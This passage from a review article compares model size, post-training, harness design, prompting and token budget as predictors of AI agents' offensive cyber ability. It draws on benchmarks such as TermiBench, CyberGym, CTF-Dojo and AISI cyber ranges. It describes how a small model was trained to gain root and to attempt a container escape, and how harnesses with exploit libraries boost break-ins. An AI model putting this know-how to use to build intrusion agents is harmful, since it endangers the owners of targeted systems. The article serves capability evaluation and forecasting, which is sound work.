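| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off / on | 20.0% / 30.8% |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning off / on | 27.5% / 51.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.2% |
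| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |

The two stages of training more than doubled the small model's success rate. Training adjusted only a small add-on called an adapter, so the model stayed at about 4 billion parameters. The finished model beat Gemma 4 31B by 12.5 points. The experimenters had rounded Gemma's parameters to 4 bits to fit the model on a consumer graphics card, which may have reduced its accuracy.

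For the supervised stage, Normann and colleagues wrote ten programs that each set up practice machines with one kind of weakness. Every machine had its own usernames, passwords and file locations. The researchers had DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger open-weight model, try to exploit the machines. They then trained Qwen3 4B to imitate 2,000 of its successful runs, 200 for each kind of weakness.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the small model attempted new machines by itself. It received a reward of +1 for reaching root and −1 for failing. A quick success could earn up to 0.1 more, and a response that the harness could not run lowered the reward by 0.05.

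The second stage is needed because imitation covers only situations the teacher encountered. If the model makes a mistake the teacher never made, it has no example of how to recover, and on a task with many steps it will eventually make one. Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from its own mistakes. After supervised training alone, it solved one scenario in five of ten runs and another in four of ten, and it usually failed because it ran out of rounds. After reinforcement learning, it solved both scenarios in every run.

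The content of the training examples made a large difference too. Normann and colleagues prepared six versions of the 2,000 runs and trained a copy of the same model on each. On practice machines that they had set aside for such choices, the results ranged from 51.4% to 73.2%:

| Reasoning kept in the examples | Teacher saw the solution | Teacher did not see the solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
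| Short summary | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

The best examples came from a teacher that had to find the weakness without help and whose reasoning the researchers kept in full. These runs are longer and messier, but they include exploration and recovery from dead ends, which a teacher given the solution can skip. The model and the number of examples were the same in the best and worst versions, so the gap of nearly 22 points between them comes from the examples alone.

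With every reward scheme the researchers tried, success on the set-aside machines peaked and then declined as training continued, while success on the training machines stayed high. With one scheme that gave a bonus for using few rounds, success on the set-aside machines fell from 90% to 75%, apparently because the model had learned to try familiar tricks before checking whether they applied.

Results from the models without special training also give the training view some support. Qwen3 4B did twice as well as Qwen3 8B with reasoning turned off, probably because the 4B model is an updated version from July 2025 and the 8B model is the original release. Llama 3.2 3B is nearly the same size as Qwen3 4B but scored less than a quarter as much. Letting Qwen3 14B reason before each action, an ability it gained in post-training, added 24 points.

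Size still had an effect among these models. In the original Qwen3 releases, the 14B model beat the 8B model by about 21 points with reasoning on and by 7.5 points with reasoning off. How far it led therefore depended on a setting unrelated to parameter count.

### What the small model did not learn

The test results would mean little if the model had seen the answers during training, so Normann and colleagues kept every program name, password and file path in the twelve scenarios out of the training machines. They scanned the teacher's runs for these details and found none. They made all their choices about examples, rewards and settings on the set-aside machines, and used the twelve scenarios only for the final test.

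These controls rule out memorised answers, but the training still covered most of the same kinds of weakness. Ten of the twelve scenarios belong to families that appeared in training. The eleventh had no close equivalent in training, but the untrained model could already solve it. The researchers withheld the twelfth scenario's family from training. In that family, the attacker has to break out of a software container, an isolated environment that shares the host machine's operating system.

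| Model | Eleven other scenarios (110 runs) | Withheld family (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B after both stages | 110 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no special training | 87 | 10 |

The small model almost always failed on the withheld family, though it had a perfect score on everything else. The larger model solved that scenario every time. In all eight failures, the small model identified the opportunity but did not complete the escape, and then repeated actions that had already failed. Normann and colleagues suggest that it had learned too little about container software in pretraining. They cite earlier evidence that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour a model already has.

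If this is right, post-training can make a small model reliable at what it has partly learned, but it can't supply missing knowledge. A larger model may have absorbed more of that knowledge in pretraining. Size would then still be important in real intrusions, where an attacker can't choose the weaknesses. But the evidence is ten runs on one scenario, and Gemma differs from Qwen3 in training data as well as size.

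The 20-round limit also favours the trained model, which had practised with the same limit and learned to be quick. It succeeded within five rounds in 78.3% of runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. When the researchers reran the test with 240 runs per model and measured success within 60 rounds, the trained model reached 90.0% and Gemma 89.2%. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 52.5% within 20 rounds in the main test to 92.5% within 60. Most of the small model's lead over larger ones therefore came from speed. The extra rounds removed much less of its gain over its untrained version, which reached only 47.5% within 60 rounds of the rerun.

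A model's chance of finishing a long attack is roughly *pⁿ*, where *p* is the chance of success at each step and *n* is the number of steps. The model can raise that chance by making fewer errors per step or by taking fewer steps, and training can help with both.

The same rerun tested shorter instructions. When the prompt only stated the task, the untrained model's success rate within 20 rounds fell from 42.1% to 21.7%. The trained model's rate stayed between 88.3% and 91.7% with all three prompts tested. Part of what the model learned in training may therefore be how to approach the task, which a good prompt can partly supply.

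Someone who favours size could also point out that the small model learned from a large one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which solved 99.2% of the runs and whose files take up about 20 times as much memory. A small model may be able to learn a skill that only a larger model could have demonstrated first. Size would then matter more for creating the skill than for using it.

### Training for other work

Few developers have trained agents on cyber tasks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes most offensive agents as general models that call security tools, and post-training in security environments as underexplored. It predicts that cyber agents will follow software engineering agents, which developers now train directly on their tasks. One reason for the delay, according to Zhuo and colleagues in *Cyber-Zero*, is that records of agents solving CTF challenges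 are scarce, because most organisers take the challenges offline after the contest. Training on cyber tasks can outweigh a large difference in size. It raised Qwen3-32B to 33.4% on the CTF collections, above far larger models that had not been trained this way.

Training for one kind of agent work does not necessarily help with another. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested three 32-billion-parameter models tuned to repair software: SWE-Gym-32B, R2E-Gym-32B and OpenHands-LM-32B. All three do well on a standard repair test, but none solved more than 2.0% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, even though they ran in OpenHands, the harness they were tuned for. The best model without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9%.

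Wang and colleagues explain that a repair often involves a small change in one place. To reproduce a flaw, the agent has to work out how an input travels from the program's entry point to the faulty code. The 2025 scores don't show whether repair training did any harm, because the study did not test the same models without it. A low score can also have a trivial cause, as with OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved only about 2.5%, largely because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation.

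The nearest thing to the missing comparison comes from Zhuo and colleagues, on CTF tasks. They tested the SWE-agent-LM models, which other developers had made by tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct for software repair, and also Qwen2.5-Instruct models without such tuning:

| Model | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 10.8% | 23.2% |
| SWE-agent-LM (tuned for software repair) | 0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct after cyber training | 16.8% | 27.9% |
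| SWE-agent-LM after cyber training | 16.7% | 26.3% |

At both sizes, the repair-tuned model scored more than 10 points below the Qwen2.5-Instruct model. Repair training may not explain the whole gap, since the two families may have started from different models. Cyber training easily reduced the gap to less than 2 points, so it probably did not come from a lack of skill. The 7-billion-parameter model scored zero on 323 tasks, many of them at high-school level, which suggests that it could not work properly with the harness. Normann and colleagues' warning about mismatched harnesses applies here too.

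The table also shows that training can reverse a ranking by size. The 32-billion-parameter SWE-agent-LM scored 12.7% before cyber training, less than the 7-billion-parameter version scored after it. Forecasters therefore need to know what a model's agent training was for as well as whether it was extensive, and developers often don't disclose its purpose.

### Release date as a rival predictor

Release dates are public, so a forecaster can use them when training details are secret. The best-known trend in cyber ability by release date comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

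Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, describes the method, which he borrowed from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Evaluators estimate how long each task takes a person and then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. A standard form of the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *H* is the horizon and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half. In June 2025, Peters found a best horizon of about 6 minutes, doubling roughly every 5 months.

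Lyptus used 291 tasks, and ten security professionals calibrated how long they take humans, as Clark reported in *Import AI 452* (2026). The tasks came from seven collections, including CyberGym and the three main CTF collections, and the models ranged from GPT-2 in 2019 to releases from early 2026. The time horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months from 2024 onwards, or about 4.3-fold a year. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 3.2 hours.

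The horizons depend heavily on how the evaluators run the test. Going from 6 minutes to about 3 hours takes five doublings, but Peters's results and the release of GPT-5.3 Codex are only about eight months apart, long enough for fewer than two doublings at either study's rate. Differences in tasks, time estimates and limits on each attempt must account for most of the jump.

The token budget alone can have a large effect. When Lyptus raised its usual limit of 2 million tokens per attempt to 10 million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is about 1.8 doublings, or as much as ten months of progress on the trend since 2024. The researchers took this as a sign that they were still underestimating the pace. The rerun covers only one model, but a forecast based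 on release dates still has to state the token budget.

Lyptus found that open-weight models lag the closed frontier by 5.7 months. The doubling time is also 5.7 months, so the open-weight horizon would be about half the frontier's. The lag estimate rests on a single model, GLM-5, but it falls within AISI's range of four to seven months, which The Decoder reported in *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. The frontier trend depends less on any one model. When AISI left out one model at a time from its own cyber data, which excluded the later Claude Mythos Preview, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

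A smooth trend over time doesn't show that training is the cause, because developers change model size as well as training between releases. They use more and better pretraining data, add reinforcement learning on tasks with tools, and teach models to reason for longer and keep track of longer texts. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3, the next model in the Lyptus series, had 175 billion, so the early part of the trend includes a more than hundredfold increase in size. Developers haven't published parameter counts for most of the recent models, so outsiders can't separate the effects of size and training.

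Newer models are also more likely to have seen solutions to older tasks, which circulate online, and this would make progress look faster than it is. Wang and colleagues checked for this in CyberGym by comparing success on flaws disclosed before and after the end of each model's training data. They found no significant difference for any of four closed models. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones, but with only 142 newer flaws, this difference could be due to chance.

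Release date also can't explain differences between models of the same generation. In the Palisade test, Qwen3.6-27B completed the task more often than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but gained root less often. The two Qwen3.5 models' rates of gaining root differed by 28 points.

Anyone can also keep training an open-weight model after its release, and neither the release date nor the parameter count reflects that extra training. In 2026, Normann and colleagues raised the success rate of a model released in 2025 from 40.8% to 93.3%. The final training runs used about $121 of computing time, excluding the cost of collecting examples and trying out settings.

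## The view that tools, prompting and token budget matter more than size

Proponents of this view argue that many published gaps between small and large models come from poor tools, poor prompts or attempts that ended too early. In their most striking example, a 4-billion-parameter model broke into 137 of 230 practice machines with one harness but only 1 machine with another. The main evidence against them comes from tests that keep the harness fixed and swap in newer models.

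### One model, two harnesses

*Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced TermiBench, a set of 510 practice machines. Each machine runs one service with a publicly documented flaw, and most also run up to seven harmless services that the agent has to rule out. The agent starts with only a range of network addresses and succeeds if it obtains a shell, a session in which it can run its own commands on the machine. It does not need administrative control.

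The researchers tested agents on 230 of these machines. Each agent had five attempts per machine and needed to succeed only once. They compared their own harness, TermiAgent, with VulnBot, an earlier harness designed for CTF competitions. The table shows how many machines each combination broke into.

| Model | TermiAgent (of 230) | VulnBot (of 230) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 137 | 1 |
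| Qwen3-8B | 131 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 116 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 118 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 91 | 3 |

Mai and colleagues say the 4-billion-parameter model performed comparably to Qwen3-30B and the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The harness mattered far more than model size. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter model in TermiAgent broke into more than four times as many machines as DeepSeek-V3 did in VulnBot.

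Size still had an effect among the smallest models, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded on only about half as many machines as the 4-billion one. Above 4 billion parameters, the results are too uncertain to rank the models. All the machines derive from 30 flaws, so a model that can exploit one flaw probably succeeds on several machines. The paper reports 131 successes for Qwen3-8B, but its breakdown by the number of services on each machine adds up to 111. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it is a doubtful stand-in for a large model.

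Allowing five attempts also hides differences between models. A model with a 20% chance per attempt gets into a machine 67% of the time, and a model with a 50% chance gets in 97% of the time. The second model is 2.5 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but its five-attempt score is less than 1.5 times as high.

### How a harness can make up for size

TermiAgent does much of the planning and remembering for the model. It records the attack as a tree that branches from the target machine to its services, and from each service to the possible ways in. It lists which branches the agent has tried and ranks the rest by how likely they are to work. Before each decision, it shows the model only the notes from the relevant branch, shortened to suit the decision, so the model doesn't have to find the useful facts in a long record of failed attempts.

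The harness also comes with a library of ready-made exploits, so a model that can't write an exploit can still choose one. Mai and colleagues used a language model to package 1,378 exploits from public code repositories, each with a short manual, and added 1,077 from Metasploit, an open-source collection.

The researchers removed these parts one at a time and reran Qwen3-30B to measure what each contributed. Without the packaged public exploits, the model broke into 83 machines, down from 118. When the harness showed it the entire tree instead of the relevant branch, it lost 79 of its 118 successes. The losses were greatest on machines with eight services, which require the most tracking.

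A little arithmetic shows why this helps weaker models most. Suppose an attack takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 35% of its attempts, and one at 80% finishes 11%, so the better model succeeds more than three times as often. Now suppose that the harness handles seven of the steps with 95% reliability and leaves three to the model. The chances of finishing become

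0.95⁷ × 0.90³ = 51% and 0.95⁷ × 0.80³ = 36%.

Both models improve, and the better one now succeeds only 1.4 times as often as the other. The harness would limit even a perfect model to finishing 0.95⁷ = 70% of attempts.

The steps that TermiBench leaves to the model are also fairly easy. The researchers tested their packaging method on 231 public repositories, which covered all 30 flaws in the benchmark. An agent with such a library mostly has to work out which service is vulnerable and match it to an existing exploit. This skill is useful to measure because many real intrusions use known flaws. But the test gives little evidence about flaws without published exploits, or about attacks that move through a network, since it ends at the first machine.

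A harness can also make models look alike by holding back the strongest. GPT-5 broke into fewer machines with TermiAgent than Qwen3-4B did. Mai and colleagues also ran four of the models on 33 tasks from Auto-Pen-Bench, a collection in the style of CTFs that comes with a simple agent of its own:

| Model | Built-in agent (of 33) | VulnBot (of 33) | TermiAgent (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 4 | 10 |
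| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 3 | 11 |

GPT-5 ranked first with the built-in agent but last with VulnBot, below an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that its training data included the benchmark's published solutions, which use the built-in agent. In VulnBot, GPT-5 wrote commands about 40% longer than DeepSeek-V3's, often joining several together, and the harness could not run them properly.

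### Prompting aids and hints

A harness can also help by changing what a model reads and writes before each command. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* tested five such aids on the twelve scenarios from Happe and colleagues. The experimenters first reviewed failed attempts, in which small models had repeated commands, ignored useful output, searched without a plan and called tools that did not exist. Some also could not provide the necessary knowledge even when asked for it directly.

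The study was factorial, meaning that the experimenters tried five aids in every combination to see what each one adds. That gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but one aid, retrieval, worked only through another, analysis, so only 24 were distinct. The experimenters ran all 24 on Llama 3.1 8B with a one-line hint for each scenario. The effects below are averages across these combinations. The figure for analysis uses only combinations without retrieval, and the figure for retrieval uses only combinations with analysis.

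| Aid | What it does | Average change in scenarios solved (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Asks the model to interpret the latest output before it continues | +2.1 |
| Chain of thought | Has the model reason step by step before each command | +0.8 |
| History compression | Keeps all past commands but only the latest output | +0.8 |
| Retrieval | Looks up passages in two public security references | +0.3 |
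| Checklist | Lists common weaknesses and ways to look for them | −0.5 |

Analysing command output helped most, and the ten best combinations all included it. It addresses the model's failure to use what earlier commands revealed. The study also lists retrieval among the main drivers, but on average retrieval added very little once the model was analysing output. The smaller effects may be noise, since they come from one model and three attempts per scenario.

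The experimenters then compared models with and without the full set of aids, and with and without hints:

| Model | No help | Hints only | Aids only | Aids and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B (tuned for cybersecurity) | 8% | 25% | 17% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |
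| GPT-4o | 42% | 67% | not tested | not tested |

With both aids and hints, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B solved as many scenarios as GPT-4o did with hints alone. The study concludes that small models had scored badly because they lacked a good harness rather than capacity.

But unlike TermiAgent, the aids did not cancel out the effect of size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's odds of success were 2.2 times those of the 8-billion one without any aids and 2.5 times with all of them, so its advantage stayed about the same. The aids leave the decisions to the model and supply no ready-made exploits, which may be why they improved both models without narrowing the gap between them.

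The aids raised the small models only from one scenario to two when used without the hints. The study attributes this to the difficulty of discovery, or finding which of a machine's many features is the weak point. Without hints, no model, including GPT-4o, searched files for stored passwords. Human testers do this routinely, but the checklist didn't cover it. In one scenario, every model listed the vulnerable program along with similar harmless ones, then tried to exploit only the harmless ones.

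A hint narrows the search, and the aids then help the model act on what it finds. Hints can also mislead. One hint was a warning about "bad sudo binaries" (sudo is the program that grants temporary administrative rights). The 8-billion-parameter model found the weakness but interpreted the hint as advice to leave it alone.

The study suggests that, in practice, the output of existing scanning tools could give the agent similar hints, but it didn't test this. Training is an alternative to hints. The 4-billion-parameter model that Normann and colleagues trained succeeded in about nine out of ten attempts on the same scenarios, even when the prompt only stated the task. A better harness and better training may therefore fix some of the same weaknesses.

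### The tools on the machine

The software installed on the agent's machine also affects its success rate. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* tested ten models from seven companies on all 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench. Running the agent on Kali Linux with over 100 security tools, rather than on general-purpose Ubuntu Linux, raised the same model's success rate by 9.5 percentage points, equivalent to 19 more tasks.

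Prompting helped much less. Tips for each task category and prompts the system wrote for itself often lowered scores once the good tools were in place. Pairs of the same model consistently did better than pairs that split planning and execution between models of different grades, so a large planner may not be enough to compensate for a small executor.

The choice of model still mattered a great deal. Claude 4.5 Opus solved 59% of the tasks and Gemini 3 Pro solved 52%. This gap between two leading models is more than half the size of the gain from better tools. The study found that tools and model choice affected performance most.

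### Token budget

A larger token budget is the simplest change, since an operator only has to pay for it. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven closed models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges: the 32-step corporate network described earlier and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Progress rose log-linearly with the token budget, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps:

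average steps completed = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(tokens),

where *a* and *b* differ between models. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%, and the curves had not levelled off. The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, work that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 6 hours of the 14 needed for the whole attack.

This kind of scaling could let small models catch up. A dense 4-billion-parameter model needs roughly an eighth of the computation per token of a 32-billion one, so it can process about eight times as many tokens with the same total computation. On a log-linear curve, that gives 90% of the gain from a tenfold increase in tokens, or up to 53% at the steepest rate AISI measured. The larger model would have to outperform the smaller one by more than that with the same number of tokens to justify the extra computation.

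But this assumes that small models use extra tokens as well as frontier models do, and there are signs that they don't. In the Linux privilege-escalation study, Llama 3.1 8B produced almost four times as much output as GPT-4o mini but solved fewer scenarios. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, examines the budget effect across more models. On 71 CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On the corporate network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off.

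Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the oldest and newest of the five models, probably levelled off for opposite reasons. Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps on average, whereas Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability. If a model can't get past a step, a larger budget mostly leads to more failed attempts at it.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared generations of models on the CTF tasks. Newer models solved tasks that older ones never did, solved tasks more consistently and used fewer tokens. The first two gains were largest on the harder tasks. A low token budget can hide much of this progress. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports AISI's estimates that the time horizon for cyber tasks doubles every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and every 40 to 50 days with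 50 million. When Lyptus reran GPT-5.3 Codex with five times the token budget, its time horizon more than tripled, which also suggests that recent models make good use of extra tokens.

AISI's results weaken the idea that a larger token budget can replace a better model. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average on the corporate network rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. If GPT-4o gained the full 59%, or one step, for every tenfold increase in tokens, it would need eight such increases, a budget 100 million times as large, to match Opus 4.6. This extrapolation is only illustrative, but the difference between the models is far larger than the effect of any budget AISI tried.

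The same limit appears on the industrial range, "Cooling Tower", where the best models in the original study averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of seven steps and never got beyond three. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. It is unknown how much of that improvement came from model size.

### Small models and the Mythos flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, and publicised several serious flaws it had found in widely used software. Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws, replied that small open-weight models could recover much of the same analysis. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he argues that a company's advantage in this field comes from its system of targeting, checking and repair, not from any particular model.

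He divides the work into searching a large body of code, recognising a flaw, checking whether it is real, repairing it and, sometimes, building a working exploit. Each task depends on the model to a different degree. A cheap model that is adequate at recognising flaws can scan all the code, whereas an expensive one can scan only selected parts. He argues that this wider coverage can make up for the cheaper model's lower intelligence.

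AISLE gave eight models, most of them open-weight, the faulty function from the FreeBSD operating system, with some context about what it does. All eight recognised the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters. The models differed widely on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, where AISLE graded their analyses from A+ to F. AISLE later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each, to see whether they recognised it was now safe.

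| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Repaired code recognised as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | B− | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 120 billion | 5.1 billion | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | F | 2 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | B+ | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 billion | 3.6 billion | C | 0 of 3 |

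The results do not follow parameter count, and Fort describes cyber capability as "jagged". In a third test, which supports this description, models assessed a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b gave the right answer, while GPT-OSS-120b and many large closed models did not.

However, these models come from several developers and differ in much besides size. The two GPT-OSS models are the only pair from one family in the table. The larger did much better on the OpenBSD flaw and the repaired code, and the smaller did better only on the third test. Most results come from a single response, so another run could change some of the grades.

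Critics replied that AISLE had already done the hardest part of the work. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that the models were told which code to examine and what kind of problem to expect. One commenter in the discussion thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding the needle in a haystack. In his post, Fort concedes that the tests do not show small models discovering and exploiting the flaws from start to finish, but argues that a good harness would isolate the suspicious code first.

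The commenter also complained about false alarms. In 12 of the 18 runs on repaired code, the models reported a flaw that wasn't there. Suppose a system scans 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a flaw. If the model catches all ten but raises a false alarm on two-thirds of the others, it produces 6,660 false reports, and only about one report in 670 is genuine. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code may well be lower, since recently repaired functions are especially confusing. But scanning everything with a cheap model works only if something else can check its reports at low cost.

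Fort takes the false alarms as further evidence that the surrounding system is essential. AISLE's own record of over 180 confirmed flaws in more than 30 software projects gives this some support. But the record doesn't show that small models are enough, because AISLE combines proprietary models with open ones it has trained further, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). AISLE also sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that systems matter more than models.

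The evidence is weakest for multi-step exploitation, which takes many correct judgements in a row rather than the one needed to recognise a flaw in a selected function. AISLE asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible outlines, but nobody ran any of them. When AISLE added a practical constraint that Mythos had overcome with a multi-part attack, no model arrived at the same method, though several proposed others. Fort suggests that Mythos stands apart in this kind of invention. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models* also notes that Mythos may keep an edge in building usable exploits.

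### Newer models in the same harness

If the harness explained most of the differences between models, changing the model inside a fixed harness would have little effect. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested this on 104 web-application CTFs released by the security company XBOW.

The study used three general coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, with no special security features, and compared their results with published scores for two specialised harnesses. MAPTA divides the work between a coordinator and other roles, including one that checks whether an exploit worked. PentestGPT V2 adds memory, an estimate of how hard each task is and a systematic search over possible attacks. The percentages below are averages over two complete runs, except for the published scores.

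| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi to Codex | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 67.3% |
| Codex to MAPTA | GPT-5 | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| Codex to PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| Default to detailed security prompt | GPT-5 in Codex | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | Codex | 67.3% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | Codex | 67.3% | 92.3% |

Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 cut the share of failed tasks from 32.7% to 7.7%, a larger improvement than any change of harness in the study. Specialised harnesses also helped, but the detailed security prompt scored below the default, as did a second security prompt, which averaged 61.5%.

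The two harnesses helped about equally when measured by the share of failures they removed. MAPTA removed 29% of the failures seen with GPT-5 in Codex, and PentestGPT V2 removed 26% of those seen with GPT-5.2. The absolute gain was smaller with GPT-5.2, but there were also fewer failures to remove, so the smaller gain is weak evidence that better models need less help.

A second attempt made up for the lack of a specialised harness. Codex with GPT-5 solved 77.9% of the tasks in at least one of its two runs, slightly more than MAPTA's published score, and Codex with GPT-5.2 solved 88.5%. The specialised harnesses appear to find a solution more efficiently on the first attempt. MAPTA's reported cost per task was also lower, at $0.206 compared with $0.266 for Codex with GPT-5.

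The researchers gave each newer model a higher spending limit, which is an obvious flaw in the comparison. The limit was $0.75 per task for GPT-5, $1.50 for GPT-5.2 and $5.00 for GPT-5.5. To check whether this explained the gain, they counted only the tasks GPT-5.5 solved for $0.75 or less. There were 89, compared with the 81 that GPT-5 solved over both of its runs. GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens in total than GPT-5, 103 million compared with 184 million, so a larger token budget can't account for its lead.

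The estimates for the specialised harnesses are less reliable. Dhakal and colleagues did not run MAPTA or PentestGPT V2 themselves, and they had to repair about 40 of the tasks, so their version differs from the one used for the published scores. The tasks are also public, so newer models may have read about them in training, although the researchers planted new flags before each run.

The apparent disagreement between this study and TermiBench about how much the harness matters comes from their very different baselines. VulnBot barely worked on TermiBench, even with DeepSeek-V3, so a better harness had a lot of room to improve the results. Codex is already a competent agent that can write a program, run it, read the result and try again, which is much of what an attacker needs for web tasks. The choice of harness can therefore account for nearly all of the difference between two scores when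 one harness doesn't suit the task, but for only 5 to 10 points when both are sound.

The rise from 67.3% to 92.3% shows that the model matters within a good harness, but it doesn't show that size caused the improvement. OpenAI does not disclose these models' sizes, so the newer ones may be larger, better trained or both. The CTF-Dojo size series is the nearest equivalent for open-weight models of known size. It also used a fixed harness and turn limit, so neither can explain why the larger models scored higher.

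## Total parameters or active parameters

The CTF-Dojo size series contains only dense models, but most of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, about 21 times as many as Qwen3-32B, but it uses only 37 billion per token, or 16% more. It scored 30.3% on the CTF-Dojo test tasks, compared with 22.0% for Qwen3-32B, an improvement that is small relative to the difference in total parameters but large relative to the difference in active parameters.

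The active count is also less exact than the total count. Machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka warns that developers don't all calculate it the same way. Some may include the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, while *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) excludes them.

### Stored knowledge and computation

The total count limits how much a model can know, because every fact must be stored in the parameters, including those of experts that are inactive for most tokens. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li asked models about 1,300 questions, many on obscure facts such as the year a museum opened. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, the total count accounted for 67% of the variation in scores, and the active count accounted for 41%.

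An attacker needs many facts of this kind, such as where a program stores passwords or which version of a service has a known flaw. Li's project began with a question about a CTF contest at a Chinese university. In 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but produced made-up names for its challenges. By April 2026, several models could list real challenges from more than one year.

The active count may matter more for working out what to do next, because it sets the computation per token. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained families of models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the number of experts in each layer and the number used per token. Adding experts steadily improved trivia answers. It improved school mathematics only up to a point, then results sometimes got worse even though the pretraining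 loss kept falling. Models with more active parameters achieved better peak results in mathematics. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at answer time changed this pattern.

The decline may partly reflect a shortage of training text. Mathematical reasoning peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. The earlier *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) also found that adding experts did not reliably help models find the shortest path through an unfamiliar network. Active parameter count predicted success on that task better than total parameter count.

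Neither study tested cyber tasks, but the CTF-Dojo results allow an indirect check. If small models fail mainly because they lack knowledge, giving them published solutions should help them more than large ones. Zhuo and colleagues tried this on the 658 challenges in their training collection, although only 150 had a matching solution. Qwen3-14B gained 8.2 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3 only 3.5, as the knowledge explanation predicts. But Qwen3-Coder, a mixture-of-experts model with 480 billion total parameters, gained 8.6 points, slightly more than Qwen3-14B.

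### Training compute

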